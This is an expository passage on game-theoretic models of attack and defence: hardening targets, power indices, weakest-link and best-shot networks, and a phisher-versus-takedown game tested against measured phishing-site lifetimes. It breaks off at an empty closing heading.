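A defender can also spend money on the targets themselves, for example by reinforcing the silos. Shubik and Weber assume that a small investment c in a site of hardness γ raises its hardness by (1 − γ)c, a fraction c of its remaining weakness. Raising a site's hardness from 1/2 to 3/4 then takes about 0.69 units of capital, and raising it from there to 7/8 takes the same amount again.

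When both sides have equal forces and divide them the same way, each site survives with a probability equal to its hardness. The return on capital at a site is then its marginal worth times 1 − γ. If all three sites start at hardness 1/2, these returns are 1/2 at site 1, 3/4 at site 2 and 1 at site 3, so the first money goes to site 3.

As site 3 gets harder, the return on strengthening it falls, because it has less weakness left to remove. The return at site 2 rises, because site 2 is most useful when site 3 survives with it. If γ₃ is site 3's hardness, the return is 2(1 − γ₃) at site 3 and 1/4 + γ₃ at site 2. The two are equal when γ₃ reaches 7/12, after about 0.18 units of capital. From there, additional capital is best split evenly between sites 2 and 3, until site 1 becomes worth strengthening at about 1.32 units.

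| Total capital | Spent on sites 1, 2, 3 | Hardness of sites 1, 2, 3 | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.18 | 0, 0, 0.18 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.58 | 1.42 |
| 1.32 | 0, 0.57, 0.75 | 0.50, 0.72, 0.76 | 2.22 |

As the capital grows without limit, the expected worth approaches 4, and the three sites receive nearly equal shares of the money. It is therefore best to fund the most valuable site first, but not to spend everything there. Spending all 1.32 units on site 3 would give an expected worth of 1.98, compared with 2.13 from spreading them evenly over the three sites.

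The 1978 text wrongly has both sides divide their forces in proportion to marginal worth alone even when the sites differ in hardness. The central result assumes the same contest rule, and so the same hardness, at every target. With unequal hardness, the factor p(1 − p) no longer drops out of the marginal returns. If the two sides have equal forces, the correct division is in proportion to marginal worth times γ(1 − γ).

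The extra factor is largest at a hardness of 1/2 and shrinks as a target becomes nearly certain to survive or fall. Additional troops make the most difference where the outcome is most in doubt. Suppose site 3 has a hardness of 0.9 and the other two remain at 1/2:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal worth | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Share of forces by the 1978 formula | 25% | 40% | 35% |
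| Marginal worth × γ(1 − γ) | 0.35 | 0.575 | 0.18 |
| Correct share of forces | 32% | 52% | 16% |

Under the 1978 division, the last unit of force at site 3 adds only 36% as much as it would at either of the other sites, so both sides would want to move forces away from site 3. The payoff changes less than the division does. When m is 1/2, a defender who switches to the correct division while the attacker keeps the 1978 one raises the expected worth from 2.05 to about 2.08.

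This correction does not change the hardening plan. If the two sides have equal forces and divide them in the same way, the forces cancel at every site and each site survives with probability γ, whichever formula they use. The two formulas also nearly agree early in the plan, differing by less than one percentage point at each site when site 2 joins.

### The commander and the budget-setter

The analysis so far takes the size of the forces as given. Shubik and Weber model the choice of size as a separate stage, in which each side pays for its forces before dividing them. They separate the stages because different authorities make the two decisions at different times. A defence department decides how large the forces should be and has to justify the cost to the rest of the government. A commander then decides where to send them.

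The commander's stage can be a zero-sum game that doesn't require comparing missiles with money, but the budget-setter has to make that comparison because the payoff is v(S) minus the cost of the forces. The budget-setter's stage is also not constant-sum, since both sides can waste money on an arms race that leaves their relative strength unchanged. Shubik and Weber consider this part of their model far less satisfactory than the analysis of hardening.

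The missile example shows how the stages fit together. Suppose m is 1/2, every site has hardness 1/2, and the attacker has one unit of force:

| Defender's force | Chance that each site survives | Expected worth | Gain from the last unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| 2 | 59% | 1.657 | 0.407 |
| 3 | 63% | 1.902 | 0.245 |
| 4 | 67% | 2.074 | 0.172 |

If a unit of force costs 0.3 of the system's worth, the defence department should buy only two units. It should also consider the cost of hardening, because about 0.48 units of capital spent on hardening would add as much as the second unit of force. The commander doesn't need to know any of these prices. The best division also hardly changes as the force grows. Site 2 gets a third of the forces at every level, and site 3's share rises only from 44% to 46%.

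The table takes the attacker's forces as given. When both sides choose how much to spend, a fixed equilibrium is harder to sustain, because a side that expects to lose money can stay out. Kovenock and Roberson report results by Snyder and by Klumpp and Polborn for two equal players who pay for their forces and compete for a majority of battlefields under the lottery rule. Each player's spending on a battlefield is proportional to the chance that the battlefield will be decisive. With five battlefields, each player spends 47% of the prize for an even chance of winning it, which leaves a small expected profit. With seven, each would have to spend 55% and would expect to lose money, so no fixed equilibrium exists.

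Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026), in *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, worked out how mild the contest rule must be to guarantee a unique fixed equilibrium when the players' costs may differ. In their model, n battlefields count equally and the prize depends on how many each player wins. If the prize rule treats both players alike, the guarantee holds when m is at most 1/⌈n/2⌉, where ⌈n/2⌉ is half the number of battlefields, rounded up. If the prize rule may favour one side, as when a defender needs eight of ten nodes to survive, the limit is 1/n. Above either limit, some prize rule has no fixed equilibrium once the players' costs differ enough.

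For ten nodes, these limits are 1/5 and 1/10. With an exponent of 1/10, doubling the force at a node raises its survival chance only from 50% to 52%, which describes few real contests. But the limits are worst cases, and some systems can allow much larger exponents. If the prize is proportional to the number of battlefields won, any m up to 1 works for any number of battlefields. The limits also apply to players who pay for what they send. A commander whose forces are already paid for has no reason to withdraw them, so the limits are more relevant to whoever sets the budget.

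### Power indices as spending rules

Voting theorists use the Shapley and Banzhaf values as power indices, which measure how often a voter's support decides the outcome. The same mathematics fits any system that works only when enough of it survives. Suppose five targets have weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and a side wins by capturing targets with a total weight of at least 4. The heavy target has 43% of the total weight, but it is essential to 14 of the 16 winning sets, while each light target is essential to only two.

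Duffy and Matros (2015), in *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games*, studied this kind of contest under the lottery rule. They extended Lake's 1979 result that two sides with equal budgets divide them in proportion to the Banzhaf index. Here, each side would put 7/11 of its budget (64%) on the heavy target and 1/11 on each of the others.

When the budgets differ, any fixed equilibrium must follow a different formula. If one side has twice the other's budget, both should send about 62% to the heavy target. Shubik and Weber's t-value gives the same figure because the stronger side wins each target with probability 2/3, whereas the Banzhaf index is correct only when that probability is 1/2. For up to four targets, however, the Banzhaf proportions hold at any budget ratio for which a fixed equilibrium exists. Duffy and Matros proved that one exists for three targets if neither budget is more than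 three times the other. For four targets, their proof covers budgets that differ by at most 22%.

The answer changes again under the winner-take-all rule. Young solved his lobbying game for substantially unequal budgets, and the resulting values lie in the least core, which in a voting game is the set of divisions that maximise the smallest total allocated to any winning set. In the five-target example, the least core gives the heavy target 3/7 of the budget and each light target 1/7, the same proportions as the weights. Every winning set then holds at least 4/7 of the strong side's budget, so a rival with less than that can never win, even if it knows the division in advance.

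The best share for the heavy target is therefore 64% in one contest and 43% in another, although the targets and their weights are the same. A defender who uses a power index to divide forces is also making an assumption about the contest rule and the opponent's budget.

*Power Indices and Security Investment Games* (Burke, 2021) reports a tournament in which players divided a budget among assets of different values and won by taking a majority of the total value. The player who allocated more to an asset won it, subject to some added noise. Burke compared four ways of dividing the budget: at random, in proportion to asset values, by the Shapley–Shubik index (the Shapley value applied to voting) and by the Banzhaf index. Shapley–Shubik generally beat Banzhaf and wasted fewer resources, though the two tended to tie as the noise increased.

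The five-target example shows how such a win can happen. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the heavy target 60% and each light target 10%, while the Banzhaf index gives 64% and about 9%. If the larger allocation wins each target, the Banzhaf player takes the heavy target and the Shapley–Shubik player takes all four light ones, which together make a majority. But a player who sends 56% to the heavy target and 11% to each of the others would beat the Shapley–Shubik player in the same way. The tournament result doesn't contradict Lake's, because Lake's players compete under the lottery rule, where such a small difference in forces barely changes the odds.

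Burke also points out that the work needed to compute either index grows exponentially with the number of assets. For 20 assets, listing every ordering for the Shapley–Shubik index would mean going through more than two quintillion of them. The Banzhaf index needs only about a million sets, but that number doubles with each asset added.

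## What changes when losing a single target is enough?

If a system can keep working after losing some of its targets, the defender can choose which ones to protect. In other systems, losing a single target is enough to defeat the defence, so the defender has to protect them all. A burglar needs only one open window to enter a house, and a dike around an island keeps the sea out only if every stretch of it holds.

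Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, call a system a weakest-link network if it fails when the attacker takes any one of its targets. At the opposite extreme, a best-shot network survives if the defender holds at least one target. Examples of best-shot networks include Shubik and Weber's doomsday devices, backup copies of the same records, and several generators that can each power a hospital.

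Oil pipelines are weakest-link networks, and so are company networks that an intruder can enter with any one stolen password. Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, give another example, airlines that transfer baggage to one another. They cite the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, in which Pan Am flight 103 was destroyed by a bomb in a bag that another airline had first screened in Malta.

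Many systems combine the two types. An online shop may need its payment gateway and at least one of two copies of its customer database. The gateway is a network with a single target, and the two copies form a best-shot network. In Kovenock and Roberson's model, the defender can have any number of networks of both types but must save all of them, while the attacker needs to bring down only one.

### Prizes instead of budgets

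The winner-take-all rule decides each target, with ties going to the defender, but neither side has a fixed budget. The attacker gains a prize v<sub>A</sub> if at least one network falls, the defender gains v<sub>D</sub> if every network survives, and each side pays for all the force it uses, win or lose. Unlike in the classic Blotto game, unused force therefore keeps its value, and either side may prefer to do nothing. Like the budget-setter's stage in Shubik and Weber's model, the game is not constant-sum.

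The result depends on a single number, the defender's relative strength:

α = v<sub>D</sub> / (v<sub>A</sub> × exposure).

Each target in a weakest-link network adds 1 to the exposure. A best-shot network with n<sub>j</sub> targets adds only 1/n<sub>j</sub> in total, so its contribution shrinks with each extra backup.

### Three entrances

Suppose a company's computer network has three entrances, and an attacker who gets through any of them can take everything. Keeping the attacker out is worth 600 to the company, getting in is worth 100 to the attacker, and a unit of force costs either side 1. The exposure is 3, so α is 600/(3 × 100) = 2.

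In equilibrium, the attacker stays away half the time. Otherwise it picks one entrance at random and sends a force that is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. The company draws one amount from the same range and puts that amount at *every* entrance.

An attacker who sends a force of 60 to one entrance gets in with probability 0.6, so its expected gain is 60, equal to the force it uses. Suppose it also sends 40 to a second entrance. The company has the same force at both, so any defence that stops the 60 also stops the 40. The attacker's chance of getting in is still 0.6, but it now uses 100 and loses 40 on average. It therefore attacks only one entrance, and picks it at random so that the company can't concentrate its force there.

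The company cannot improve on its plan either. Each entrance faces an attack one time in six, with a force anywhere from 0 to 100, so one more unit there raises the company's chance of surviving by 1/600. That increase is worth 1, the same as the unit's cost.

When an attack comes, it succeeds half the time, so the company loses its prize with probability 1/4. The company spends 150 on defence and loses another 150 to intruders on average, which leaves it with 300 of its 600, while the attacker breaks even.

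The company could also draw a separate amount for each entrance, and the result would be the same. But Kovenock and Roberson proved that in every equilibrium the attacker strikes at most one network and, if that is a weakest-link network, only one target within it. The company can always put the same force at every entrance without raising its average spending, and a second attack is then wasted.

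### Three backups

Now suppose the three targets are copies of the same records, and the attacker has to destroy them all. With the same prizes, the exposure is 1/3 and α is 18. The attacker strikes only one time in eighteen. When it strikes in the equilibrium that Kovenock and Roberson construct, it sends the same force to all three copies, anywhere from 0 to 33⅓ each, so that no copy is easier to save than the others.

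The company picks one copy at random and guards it with a force from the same range. Guarding a second copy would be a waste, because the attacker sends the same force to every copy and the company needs to save only one. The attacker doesn't know which copy is guarded, so it must send force against a possible guard at all three.

For the online shop, the exposure is 1 for the gateway plus 1/2 for the two copies, and α is 4. The attacker attacks the gateway one time in six and both copies one time in twelve, but never the gateway and the copies together. The shop guards the gateway and one of the copies.

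### What if the values simply add up?

The alternative is to give each target its own value, as in the classic game. If each of the three targets is worth 200 to the defender and 33⅓ to the attacker, the prizes still total 600 and 100. Kovenock and Roberson show in their survey that a contest splits into separate contests, one for each target, when the targets' values are summed and there is no budget limit.

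| Three targets, total prizes of 600 and 100 | Chance of an attack | Chance of a loss | Defender's average spending | What the defender keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defender needs all three | 50% | 25% | 150 | 300 |
| The defender needs one particular target and either of the others | 25% | 12.5% | 75 | 450 |
| Values add up | 17% at each target | 8% at each target | 50 | 500 |
| The defender needs any one | 6% | 3% | 17 | 567 |

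When the values of the targets are added up, the defender keeps 500 on average whether the same total is split among one, three or thirty targets. The exposure is multiplied by the number of targets if the defender needs all of them, and divided by that number if it needs only one. An analyst who adds up values will therefore underestimate the danger to a weakest-link network and overestimate the danger to a best-shot one.

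The mistake may not show up in a log of past attacks, because each entrance to the company's network faces an attack one time in six, as often as each target does when the targets' values are added together. But the attacks are three times as large, because getting through any one entrance wins the whole prize.

### "We only have to be lucky once"

In 1984 the IRA bombed the Brighton hotel where Margaret Thatcher was staying but failed to kill her. In a statement afterwards, which Arce and colleagues quote, the IRA told the British government, "We only have to be lucky once," while the government would have to be lucky every time. The US congressional inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001 made the same point about terrorists. Many people in computer security also believe that an attacker who needs only one opening always has the advantage.

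In Kovenock and Roberson's model, the single opening does help the attacker, but whether it gives the attacker the upper hand depends on the prizes and the number of openings. With prizes of 600 and 100, the company is the stronger side until it has six entrances:

| Entrances | α | Chance of an attack | Chance of a breach | What the company keeps on average | Attacker's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
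| 1 | 6 | 17% | 8% | 500 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 25% | 300 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 100% | 75% | 0 | 50 |

With twelve entrances, the company does best to leave them all undefended half the time, because defending them all costs too much for what it saves. A second barrier behind each entrance would bring the chance of a breach back to 50%, if an intruder had to defeat both barriers. Each entrance would then be a best-shot network of two targets, and the exposure would fall from 12 to 6.

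The company is strong in this example only because it has more at stake. If both sides' prizes were worth 600, α would be 1/3 with three entrances, and the attacker would get in five times out of six. Halving the cost of the attacker's force has the same effect as doubling its prize, and would raise the chance of a breach through three entrances from 25% to 50%.

The model also covers only one round, while the IRA was talking about a long campaign. If the company with three entrances faced the same contest four times, with everything restored in between, it would have a 68% chance of at least one breach. The attacker would still only break even, because its failed attacks also use up resources, but that doesn't help a government that cannot recover from one successful attack.

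Another assumption is that the attacker can't see the defence before it strikes. Kovenock and Roberson justify this for borders, transport and information networks, where defenders can hide their forces or move them at random. For the three entrances, secrecy doesn't improve the company's average result. The company could openly put 100 at each entrance, and no attack would be worth its cost. It would spend 300 and keep 300, the same average as with a hidden defence, but with no breaches. For the three backups, an open defence needs 100 units in total and leaves the company with 500, compared with 567 when the attacker has to guess which copy is guarded.

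### When force does not settle each target

The lone attack depends on the winner-take-all rule. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied the weakest-link contest under the lottery rule, where a smaller force still has some chance at each target. Under this rule, the attacker attacks every target at once, and neither side randomises unless the defender is too weak. In the example with three entrances, by their formulas, the attacker sends 9 units of force to each entrance and the defender places 54 at each. The defender holds any given entrance six times out of seven, but holds all three only 63% of the time.

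The chance of a breach is therefore 37%, compared with 25% under the winner-take-all rule. The company keeps 216 on average instead of 300, and the attacker makes a profit of 10. Luck helps a weak attacker because it has three chances to win and needs only one. Clark and Konrad also found that with enough fronts the defender's payoff falls to zero, even if the defender has an advantage at each one, and that defenders sometimes put up no defence.

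### Other weapons and other networks

Arce and colleagues gave the attacker a second kind of weapon, one that does more damage for its cost but comes only in whole units. Their example is the suicide attack. The attacker still strikes at most one target, and sometimes none. It doesn't always use the more efficient weapon, but does so more often when recruiting and training become cheaper.

Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity*, applied the same reasoning to an attacker who wants to split a network into disconnected parts. The attacker randomly picks one minimal cut set and attacks every node in it. A minimal cut set is a group of nodes that splits the network if all of them fall, but not if any one of them survives. The defender guards one node in each minimal cut set.

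The layout of the network then determines the exposure. If five offices are connected in a line, losing any of the three middle ones splits the network, so the exposure is 3. If four offices are connected to a central one, only losing the centre splits the network, so the exposure is 1. With prizes of 600 and 100, an attacker would split the line 25% of the time and the star 8% of the time. The defender leaves the outer offices unguarded in both layouts, which makes sense only if all that matters is whether the remaining offices stay connected.

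### Fixed budgets

Many defenders lose any budget they don't spend. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) describes a weakest-link game of this kind, in which each side has to meet its budget only on average. The defender of n targets does as well as it would defending separate targets against an attacker with n times the budget. If the defender's budget is less than n times the attacker's, a breach is more likely than not.

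In this version of the game, a defender with eight times the attacker's budget loses only 6.25% of ten separate sites on average. If losing any one site brings down the whole system, the attacker succeeds 60% of the time.

That figure depends heavily on requiring each side to keep to its budget only on average. To reach it, the defender sometimes deploys nothing and sometimes as many as 20 units, and the attacker sometimes sends two units when its budget is one. Under this rule, a defender with ten units has a 50% chance of a breach. If neither side could ever exceed its budget, the same defender could put one unit at each site and never lose. The averaged budget suits rivals who can save up units over many rounds better than it suits a defender guarding sites for a single night.

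In Aghajan and colleagues' game, a communication link needs both of its end nodes. On any bipartite network, the defender keeps a share of links equal to its chance of saving a weakest-link network with just two targets. The attacker picks one of the two groups of nodes at random and attacks all of it, which threatens every link at one end. The defender covers both groups and puts more force on nodes with more links.

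The newest extension, *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026), allows for several kinds of defence. The attacker has a separate budget for each type of attack, and the defender has resources that may work against more than one type. Any successful attack brings down the system, and budgets again need to hold only on average.

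Suppose an attacker has 3 units for phishing and 1 for malware. The defender has 2 units of email filtering, which stops only phishing, and 4 units of analysts' time, which is fully effective against malware and 80% as effective against phishing. If the analysts work only on malware, the system stays safe 29% of the time. The best plan moves about 45% of their time to phishing, which raises the figure to 38%.

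Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn proved that their formula is exact for two types of attack. For more types, they give upper and lower bounds on the defender's chance of success. In a test with five types, the bounds differed by less than one part in ten million. They do not prove that the formula is exact in general, although their minimax argument for two types does not seem to depend on the number of types.

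## Why do phishers open so many sites, and can takedowns keep up?

In the games described so far, the battlefields exist before play begins, but a phisher can create new ones. Copying a bank's login page to a free web address costs very little, and each copy gives the takedown company one more site to find and remove. Chia and Chuang built their game around the phisher's choice of how many sites to open.

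They started from an earlier result by Kovenock and colleagues, in whose game both sides can pay to add battlefields before dividing their forces. The strong side never adds any, and the weak side does so only if its budget is below 2/n<sub>0</sub> of the strong side's, where n<sub>0</sub> is the initial number of battlefields.

Adding battlefields helps the weak side only until the strong side has no lockdowns left. In the earlier example of ten sites and an eightfold advantage, the attacker would therefore add at most six more sites.

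### From battlefields to phishes

Chia and Chuang model a contest between one phisher and one takedown company, and assume that the company is stronger. The resources are mainly time, staff, technology and infrastructure, not money. The phisher may control a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The company may have good contacts at internet providers and registrars, the firms that sell domain names. As in the classic Blotto game, unused resources are worth nothing.

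Each battlefield is a phish, and several links to the same page count as one. The phisher wins if the phish stays online long enough, though Chia and Chuang don't specify how long that is. The company wins if it removes the phish sooner. Each battlefield is winner-take-all, and ties go to the company.

A phisher can still win after the company has found the phish, because phishers have ways to delay removal. Some set a page to load on only some visits, so an investigator may find nothing there. Others take the page down and put it back later. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, found that more than 10% of phishes came back after being offline for more than an hour. A phisher with a botnet can also keep pointing a domain name at different hijacked computers, a method known as fast flux. Removing one computer then achieves little, so the company has to persuade a registrar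 to suspend the name.

In the first stage of the game, the phisher has n<sub>0</sub> phishes that the company already knows about and opens n<sub>w</sub> more. The company detects each new phish with probability P<sub>d</sub>. The phisher learns which ones the company has detected, for example from public lists of phishing sites or browser warnings. In the second stage, both sides divide their resources among the detected phishes. The phisher needs almost no resources to keep the undetected ones online.

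The phisher's expected payoff is

U = (n<sub>d</sub>/n) × π + (1 − P<sub>d</sub>)n<sub>w</sub>/n − c·n<sub>w</sub>.

The symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n<sub>w</sub> | New phishes that the phisher opens |
| n = n<sub>0</sub> + n<sub>w</sub> | All phishes, old and new |
| n<sub>d</sub> = n<sub>0</sub> + P<sub>d</sub>n<sub>w</sub> | Phishes that the company knows about, on average |
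| π | Share of the known phishes that the phisher keeps online, by Roberson's formulas with n<sub>d</sub> battlefields |
| c | Cost of creating and advertising one new phish |

The first term covers the known phishes that the phisher saves, the second covers the new ones that escape detection, and the third is the cost of opening the new ones. If every phish stayed online and new ones were free, the payoff would be 1, so c is a fraction of that maximum.

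### If the company finds every phish

Chia and Chuang worked through examples with 1,000 existing phishes and two kinds of phisher. The "strong" phisher has half the company's resources, and the "weak" one has 1/900 of them.

When detection is perfect (P<sub>d</sub> = 1), the second term of the payoff disappears. The strong phisher keeps a quarter of the phishes online, and adding more doesn't change that share, so it does best to add none, and the payoff is 1/4.

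The weak phisher starts in a much worse position. The company has 900 times the phisher's resources, close to the 1,000 times it would need to lock down all 1,000 phishes. By Roberson's formulas, it locks down each phish with probability 0.8, and the phisher saves only 0.02% of them. If the phisher raises the number of phishes to 1,800, the company no longer locks down any, and the share saved rises to 1/1,800, or about 0.06%.

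The weak phisher therefore adds at most 800 phishes, and even then the payoff stays below 0.001. It would add that many only if new phishes cost almost nothing. If each costs more than 1.6 millionths of the maximum payoff, the phisher does better to add none.

### If some phishes escape

The results change a great deal once the company misses some phishes. Suppose the phisher opens 1,000 new ones and the company detects half of them. The company then knows of 1,500 of the 2,000 total phishes and misses 500.

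The strong phisher saves a quarter of the 1,500, or 375, and keeps the 500 that the company missed. That makes 875 out of 2,000, or about 0.44 before costs. The weak phisher saves less than one of the 1,500 on average, but keeps the same 500 and gets about 0.25.

With perfect detection and the same 1,000 new phishes, the strong phisher would still get 0.25, while the weak one would get almost nothing. Better detection hurts the weak phisher most because its phishes stay online only if they go undetected.

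The best number of new phishes also has a simple formula when the company has no lockdowns. The phisher should open new phishes until the total reaches

n = √(n<sub>0</sub>(1 − P<sub>d</sub>)(1 − π)/c).

At that total, one more phish would add as much to the payoff as it costs. If the formula gives a total below n<sub>0</sub>, the phisher should open none. The table shows the results for a cost of 0.00001 per phish, the middle of the three costs in Chia and Chuang's charts:

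| Chance of detection | New phishes, weak phisher | Payoff, weak phisher | New phishes, strong phisher | Payoff, strong phisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,000 | 0.81 | 7,660 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 6,070 | 0.37 | 5,120 | 0.51 |
| 75% | 4,000 | 0.16 | 3,330 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 2,160 | 0.05 | 1,740 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both phishers open fewer phishes as detection improves. When detection is poor, the two earn nearly the same, so a phisher gains little from extra resources, and Chia and Chuang conclude that a phisher should open many phishes. When detection is good, earnings depend almost entirely on resources, so they conclude that a phisher should try to acquire a botnet or similar resources.

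They also found, to their surprise, that the weak phisher opens more phishes than the strong one. The factor 1 − π in the formula explains this. A new phish is valuable because it may escape detection. The strong phisher saves a quarter of its detected phishes anyway, so an escape is worth only three quarters as much to it.

### If more phishes leave more clues

Phishes may be easier to detect when there are many of them. Chia and Chuang give the example of Avalanche, a gang that often put about 40 phishes on one domain name. This saved money, but the takedown company could find and remove all 40 together. A phisher who registers many names may also leave the same contact details in the registration records each time.

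To allow for this, Chia and Chuang replaced the fixed chance of detection with

P<sub>d</sub> = P<sub>d0</sub> × n<sub>w</sub><sup>α</sup>,

where P<sub>d0</sub> is the baseline chance and α sets how strongly the number of new phishes affects it. If α is 0, the number has no effect. They tried α = 0.05, which turns a baseline of 50% into a 71% chance of detection when the phisher opens 1,000 phishes. (The formula can rise above 1, so it needs a cap.)

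At a cost of 0.00001 per phish and a baseline of 50%, even this small exponent cuts the weak phisher's best number of new phishes from 6,070 to about 2,600 and its payoff from 0.37 to 0.16. The weak phisher still opens more phishes than the strong one, and better baseline detection still hurts the weak one more.

Chia and Chuang also tried α = −0.2, which means that opening more phishes makes each one harder to detect. Only the cost of new phishes then limits the phisher's payoff. They had trouble finding a realistic example, but it might happen if the phishes had nothing in common and overwhelmed the company's ability to search for them.

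### What the defenders should do

In the model, defenders can make new phishes more expensive, detect more of them, or increase their advantage in resources, for instance by shutting down botnets. Chia and Chuang favour detection over higher costs, partly because of what happened when the .cn registry tightened its rules. The number of phishing domains under .cn fell, but attacks on Chinese institutions remained common because phishers moved to other domains such as .tk.

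Phishers also often paid for domain names with stolen credit cards, and about 80% of attacks at the time used hacked websites belonging to innocent people. Higher registration fees would not have directly affected those attacks.

Takedown companies could improve detection by sharing their lists of phishes. If two companies each independently detect half of the new phishes, together they detect 75%. In the table, this cuts the weak phisher's payoff by more than half and the strong one's by 30%. Chia and Chuang cite an estimate from 2008 that sharing between two real companies could have halved the lifetimes of phishes and prevented $330 million in losses a year. But the companies compete, and a better list is a selling point.

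### A share of the phishes or a number?

The model's phisher wants to keep a large *proportion* of phishes online. This is reasonable if a fixed group of potential victims is split evenly among all the phishes, because extra phishes then bring in nobody new. But c already includes the cost of advertising each new phish, and more advertising should bring more victims, so the phisher would care about the *number* of phishes that survive.

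With this aim, the limit of 800 new phishes disappears. The table shows what happens to the weak phisher under perfect detection:

| Phishes in total | Share that survives | Number that survives on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02% | 0.2 |
| 1,400 | 0.05% | 0.7 |
| 1,800 | 0.06% | 1 |
| 3,600 | 0.06% | 2 |
| 18,000 | 0.06% | 10 |

Beyond 1,800 phishes, the share that survives stays the same, so the number of survivors grows in proportion to the total. If every surviving phish earned the same amount, the phisher would keep adding more as long as each new one cost less than 1/1,800 of that amount. The phisher therefore stops at 800 because success is measured as a proportion, not because of the company's resources.

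The phishers' aim also determines which of them has more reason to open new phishes. With a 50% chance of detection, each new phish adds about 0.5 surviving phishes for the weak phisher and 0.625 for the strong one, who also saves a quarter of the detected phishes. If phishers care about the number of surviving phishes, the strong one therefore gains more from each new phish, which reverses Chia and Chuang's surprising result.

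The reversed result fits the history better. Avalanche, a very well-resourced gang, was responsible for 66% of the phishing attacks that the Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded in the second half of 2009. Chia and Chuang noticed that this conflicted with their model and suggested several explanations. The remaining attacks might also have come from a few organisations, or good detection might already have driven weak phishers out of business.

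A difference in costs would also be enough to explain it. In the table of best numbers, the weak phisher opens only about 20% to 25% more new phishes than the strong one at detection rates between 50% and 90%. If the strong phisher's cost per phish were more than a quarter lower, it would open more than the weak one, even with a proportion as the aim. Putting 40 phishes on one domain name is an obvious way to cut that cost.

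### Many phishers and several companies

The model has only one phisher, who receives the whole benefit of stretching the takedown company's resources. A real takedown company deals with many phishers at once. If one of them opens 100 new phishes, the company has less time for everyone else's, so part of the benefit goes to rivals who paid for none of the new phishes. Each phisher therefore has less reason to open phishes just to keep the company busy.

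Undetected phishes still benefit the phisher who opened them, at least until the victims run out. Chia and Chuang mention Herley and Florêncio's argument that phishing resembles overfishing, because many phishers pursue the same limited number of people who can be fooled, and each phisher's extra effort leaves fewer victims for the others. The model has only one phisher, so it doesn't include this competition.

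The assumption that the company is stronger is also questionable. One fast-flux gang used 57 domain names and 4,287 internet addresses, or about 75 for each name. Chia and Chuang recognised that such gangs had great resources, but pointed out that these were limited too. In November 2009, security workers temporarily shut down Avalanche's botnet. The gang built another, but then preferred to use it to spread malware that stole from bank accounts.

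If the phisher had twice the company's resources, the model would still work with the roles reversed, and the phisher would save three quarters of the known phishes. With 1,000 new phishes and a 50% chance of detection, 81% of all phishes would stay online.

### How long do phishing sites last?

How long phishing sites stay online gives some idea of which side is stronger. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Current State of Phishing Attack and Defence*, Moore and Clayton (2007) checked phishing sites from PhishTank, a public list that volunteers maintain, twice an hour over eight weeks in early 2007. They counted the hours from each site's first report to its removal.

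The 1,707 ordinary sites lasted 58 hours on average, but half were gone within 20 hours. A few long-lived sites raised the average, including one that stayed online for over six weeks. Moore and Clayton also tracked the "rock-phish" gang, which ran its sites through a shared pool of hijacked computers. Its domain names lasted 94 hours on average, with a median of 55 hours. The names in its newer fast-flux system lasted 19 days on average, with a median of more than eight days.

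To compare these lifetimes with the model, one has to choose how long a phish must last to count as a win for the phisher:

| Time needed for the phisher to win | Ordinary sites that last longer | Rock-phish domains that last longer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 42% | 72% |
| 2 days | 28% | 55% |
| 1 week | 7% | 16% |

(The figures for one week come from curves that Moore and Clayton fitted to the lifetimes.)

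In Chia and Chuang's model, a phisher who is weaker than the company saves at most half of the known phishes from takedown. If a win means lasting two days, the rock-phish gang saved more than half and so must have been the stronger side. If a win means lasting a week, the gang saved only 16%, which implies that it had about a third of the company's resources. The lifetimes therefore can't confirm that the company is stronger until we decide how long a phish must last to count as a win.

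Any such cut-off also leaves out the damage that a phish does before its removal. From visitor records and other traces on some of the sites, Moore and Clayton estimated that a site claimed about 25 victims if it disappeared within a day of the first report, and another ten for each extra day. At $572 per victim, a figure from the research firm Gartner, the first 25 would lose over $14,000. Chia and Chuang warn that many estimates of phishing losses are too high, but a phish could earn far less than that and still cover the cost of a cheap domain name.

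This suggests a simpler reason for opening so many sites than the one in the model. A phisher can profit from a site that the company removes on the first day, and then open another. Removal still helps, because victims keep coming as long as the site is up. A fake PayPal page on the website of the Niger Basin's water authority kept collecting responses for a month and a half.

### Replacing what the company removes

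The rock-phish gang also shows how hard it can be to count battlefields. PhishTank received 18,680 reports about the gang in those eight weeks, but Moore and Clayton traced them to 419 domain names. The gang put a different web address in each email to get past spam filters, and PhishTank recorded many of these addresses as separate sites.

Each of the gang's computers could also lead visitors to as many as 20 fake bank sites at a time. By Chia and Chuang's definition these are separate phishes, but they were not independent battlefields, because suspending one domain name could remove all the phishes under it. If a computer was taken down, the domain names switched to another in the pool and the sites stayed up.

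The gang added computers on the days when it lost old ones. The correlation between the daily numbers was 0.74, and Moore and Clayton suspect that the replacement was automatic. The correlation for domain names was only 0.37. The gang kept buying names even when its old ones still worked, probably because spam filters had begun to block the old ones. In the model, the phisher opens all the phishes at the start and can't replace any that the company removes. Chia and Chuang suggest using repeated games to add time to the model.

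The defenders seem to have worked separately. Registrars removed domain names and internet providers removed computers, but Moore and Clayton found almost no correlation between the two kinds of removal. The model treats these organisations as the resources of a single company, which can send them wherever they are most useful, so it probably overstates how well the defenders could coordinate.

### Are takedowns faster now?

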